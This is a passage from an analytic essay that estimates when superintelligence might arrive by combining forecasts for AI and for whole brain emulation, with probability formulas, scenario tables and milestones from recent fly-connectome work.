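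What Allen and Greaves wrote about AI has held up less well. They claimed that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have since trained models that complete many software tasks lasting hours, without that understanding. One reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft had pointed out in 2011 that people might build an "opaque" AI before they understood general intelligence. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045, but one of their main reasons now looks weak.

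AI Impacts concluded that Allen hadn't given enough evidence to settle the matter, and that settling it would take comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. AI now has several such measures, including time horizons and capability indices. Neuroscience has measures of recording and mapping, but none of how well researchers can turn a map into a working model. Emulation is still the better-defined goal, as it was for Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008, but progress towards it is now harder to measure than progress in AI.

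### The latest date and the earliest

The reader who raised the possibility of opaque AI also accepted that emulation was more predictable than AI, but only in how late it might arrive. A forecaster can estimate the date by which engineers should finish if they keep scaling up existing technology. The earliest possible date is much harder to predict, because a new technology that speeds up the work could appear at any time.

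Muehlhauser and Salamon illustrate the difference with an example. A man is digging a ditch ten kilometres long at 100 metres a day, so he should finish in 100 days. If twenty equally fast diggers join him after the first day, they will finish in less than a week. The original estimate was reasonable as a latest date but useless as an earliest one. A reader suggested replacing the extra diggers with mechanical excavators, which would make the error even larger.

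The distinction between the two dates is useful, but it makes the latest date seem more certain than it is. Someone digging a ditch can measure all of it before starting, whereas an emulation project can measure how much brain it still has to scan but not how many experiments it would take to discover the brain's learning rules. A comment on Kling's post describes a related problem, a "coordination" brake, in which people get no benefit from a long series of steps until they have completed all of them. Steady progress in microscopes therefore can't guarantee emulation even by a late date.

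### When emulation gives an upper bound

The first superintelligence arrives by whichever route is fastest, so it can't arrive later than superintelligence through brain emulation would. People therefore sometimes treat an emulation forecast as an upper bound on the date. This reasoning holds, but only if emulation would lead to superintelligence at all.

Brain emulation will work only if a computer can emulate the brain from data that researchers can collect. It also needs funding, and fewer than 500 people worldwide now work specifically on it. If AI is already doing most intellectual work cheaply, sponsors will have less reason to fund a more expensive way of doing it.

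Governments also have to permit the project. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so they raise legal and ethical questions that building a data center doesn't. A government that banned superintelligence would probably not make an exception for emulations. Finally, researchers would have to turn an emulated person into a superintelligence, and Chalmers doubted that emulation alone would be enough.

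If each of these conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only 41% (0.8^4). The 80% figure is invented, and it looks too high for funding.

Even when every condition holds, the bound spans a range of years. In Sandberg's model, half of the futures in which emulation succeeds produce it after 2064, and he noted a remaining chance of about 10% that success would come after this century. A forecast for the emulation route is therefore better understood as a minimum probability. If emulation has a 20% chance of producing superintelligence by some year, the overall chance by that year must be at least 20%.

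### Combining the two routes

Let A be the chance that the AI route produces superintelligence by a given year, and E the chance that emulation does. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

Chance by year t = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − E)

The product on the right is the chance that both fail. Subtracting A from the result shows how much the emulation route adds:

Increase = E × (1 − A)

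The increase is therefore largest for people who doubt the AI route. Sandberg's model gives E a value of 0.4 for 2064 (0.8 × 0.5), allowing for the chance that emulation never arrives. Someone who gives AI a 40% chance of producing superintelligence by 2064 should then put the chance by either route at 64%.

Emulation adds almost nothing to the forecast of someone who gives AI a 90% chance of producing superintelligence by 2040. In the model, emulation has about a 2% chance by then (0.8 × 0.024), which raises the total from 90% to 90.2%. If that person still gave AI only a 90% chance by 2064, emulation would raise the total to 94%.

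These calculations assume that emulation is feasible and treat the first emulation as superintelligent. Sandberg gave no probability that emulation is feasible, so the table uses 60% only as an example. The table also allows for a lag between the first emulation and superintelligence. For superintelligence to arrive by 2064, the first emulation must arrive by 2053 (the model's 25th percentile) if the lag is 11 years, or by 2040 if it is 24 years.

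| Assumptions about emulation | Emulation route by 2064 | Total if AI has 40% | Total if AI has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, no lag | 40% | 64% | 94% |
| 60% chance of being feasible, no lag | 24% | 54% | 92% |
| 60% chance, 11-year lag | 12% | 47% | 91% |
| 60% chance, 24-year lag | 1% | 41% | 90% |

The lag matters as much as feasibility but gets far less attention. With the 24-year lag, there is almost no chance that emulation leads to superintelligence by 2064. Yet lags from a few years to more than half a century are consistent with the available arguments, and 24 years is well within that range.

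The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 would make the baseline even weaker. Their median estimate gave human emulation only a 10% chance by 2075, so the chance by 2064 would be below 10%, even before allowing for any lag. That would raise the AI sceptic's estimate from 40% to less than 46%.

### How the two routes affect each other

The formula assumes that success on one route says nothing about the other. For AI and emulation that is clearly false. A more general version drops the assumption:

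Chance by year t = A + (1 − A) × (chance of emulation succeeding if AI has not)

Advanced AI would speed up brain emulation by tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing simulation software. But emulations that arrive because AI has already succeeded can't make superintelligence come earlier, so the last term includes only emulations that arrive without such help.

Suppose emulation has a 40% chance overall, rising to 60% in futures where AI succeeds. If AI also has a 40% chance, emulation must have about a 27% chance in the remaining futures to keep its overall chance at 40%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 56%, instead of the 64% it would be if they were independent. This correction may not apply to Sandberg's figure. His model includes no help from AI, so his 40% may already describe the futures in which AI hasn't succeeded.

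A bigger problem for the 64% is that the same causes could delay both AI and emulation, and the baseline is most needed when AI is delayed. Both routes need cheap computing, and hardware is the last part to arrive in most of Sandberg's futures where emulation succeeds. If AI falls short because chips stop improving, emulation will probably fall short as well. A major war or a long depression could also delay both.

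A ban on AI that exempted emulation could have the opposite effect, because sponsors might move money and talent to the only route still open. This is the strongest argument that emulation matters, but it depends on governments agreeing on a ban and keeping it for years.

The 2026 estimate of what an emulation would cost to run also includes a schedule for building one after AI has matched people. Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take two to four months, and so would scanning and reconstructing a human brain. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total. Its overall figure is about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

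Even this schedule assumes about $10 billion of equipment. A one-year scan would need some 16,000 microscopes, and a three-month scan about four times as many. The schedule also assumes that superintelligent AI has removed every delay that isn't physical, so emulation would arrive too late to affect the date of the first superintelligence. If the AI were only as capable as people, superintelligence might still be some way off, but building the emulation would take longer.

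An emulation that arrived between human-level AI and superintelligence would probably contribute little. The roughly 20,000 chips needed to run it could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. Unless AI stalls or governments restrict it, human-level AI will probably come before both emulation and superintelligence, and emulation will probably make little difference to when superintelligence arrives. The physical steps in the emulation schedule are plausible, but their durations are rough guesses about experiments nobody has done.

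### What would move the baseline

A forecaster who uses the baseline needs to know which results should change it. The best candidate is a validated emulation of a small animal, and work on the fruit fly shows how strict the validation has to be.

In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus released a wiring map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, made with Google's help. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons. The map covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so emulation modellers can now try to follow a signal from the senses to the nerves that drive the muscles. The fly "upload" of March 2026 had not done this.

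Programmers quickly connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of them did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The builder of the one that played *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, said it had been trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. This demonstration also made little use of what the virtual fly saw. Any emulation should be able to predict behaviour that its builders did not use to adjust it, and trying the *Beat Saber* demonstration on a new song is a simple version of that test.

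Press reports can blur what a test measured. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* said the 2024 brain model behind the March upload predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. But the passage it quotes from the original paper is about predicting which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. Predicting those neurons is a real success, but it doesn't show the model can control a body. Outsiders also need access to the whole system. When The Decoder covered the upload, Eon had published its code for the brain model but not for the connection between brain and body, which was the new part.

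According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. With such a recording, a modeller could test an emulation more strictly by comparing it with the original animal cell by cell.

| Observation | What it would change | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every spike from more than 90% of one animal's neurons | Neuroscience earlier | No published target |
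| A fly or zebrafish emulation that predicts new experiments, including learning | Feasibility more likely, neuroscience earlier | 2034, on Schons's schedule |
| A complete, proofread mouse wiring map | Scanning earlier | From 2033, when a US programme aims to have the infrastructure ready |
| A mouse emulation that passes the same tests as the fly | Feasibility much more likely, neuroscience earlier | 2028 for Eon's target, the 2030s for Schons's |
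| A sponsor committing tens of billions of dollars | Funding more likely, affordable hardware earlier | Any time |
| Still no industrial effort to scan whole brains | Scanning and neuroscience later | 2044, the last starting year in Sandberg's model |

If Eon misses its mouse target, that will be only weak evidence about when emulation will arrive, because a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. If Eon meets the target and independent tests confirm it, every forecast of emulation will need a major revision.

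A validated emulation of a fly brain would change forecasts of whether human brain emulation is feasible much more than forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives human emulation a 60% chance of being feasible, and thinks a validated fly emulation is three times as likely if human emulation is feasible as if it isn't. Seeing one would raise the odds of feasibility from 1.5 to 4.5, and so the probability from 60% to 82%. With an 11-year lag and a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2064 through the AI route, the overall chance by 2064 would rise from 47% to 50%, if the emulation dates stayed the same. Lowering the AI estimate from 40% to 37% would cancel that gain.
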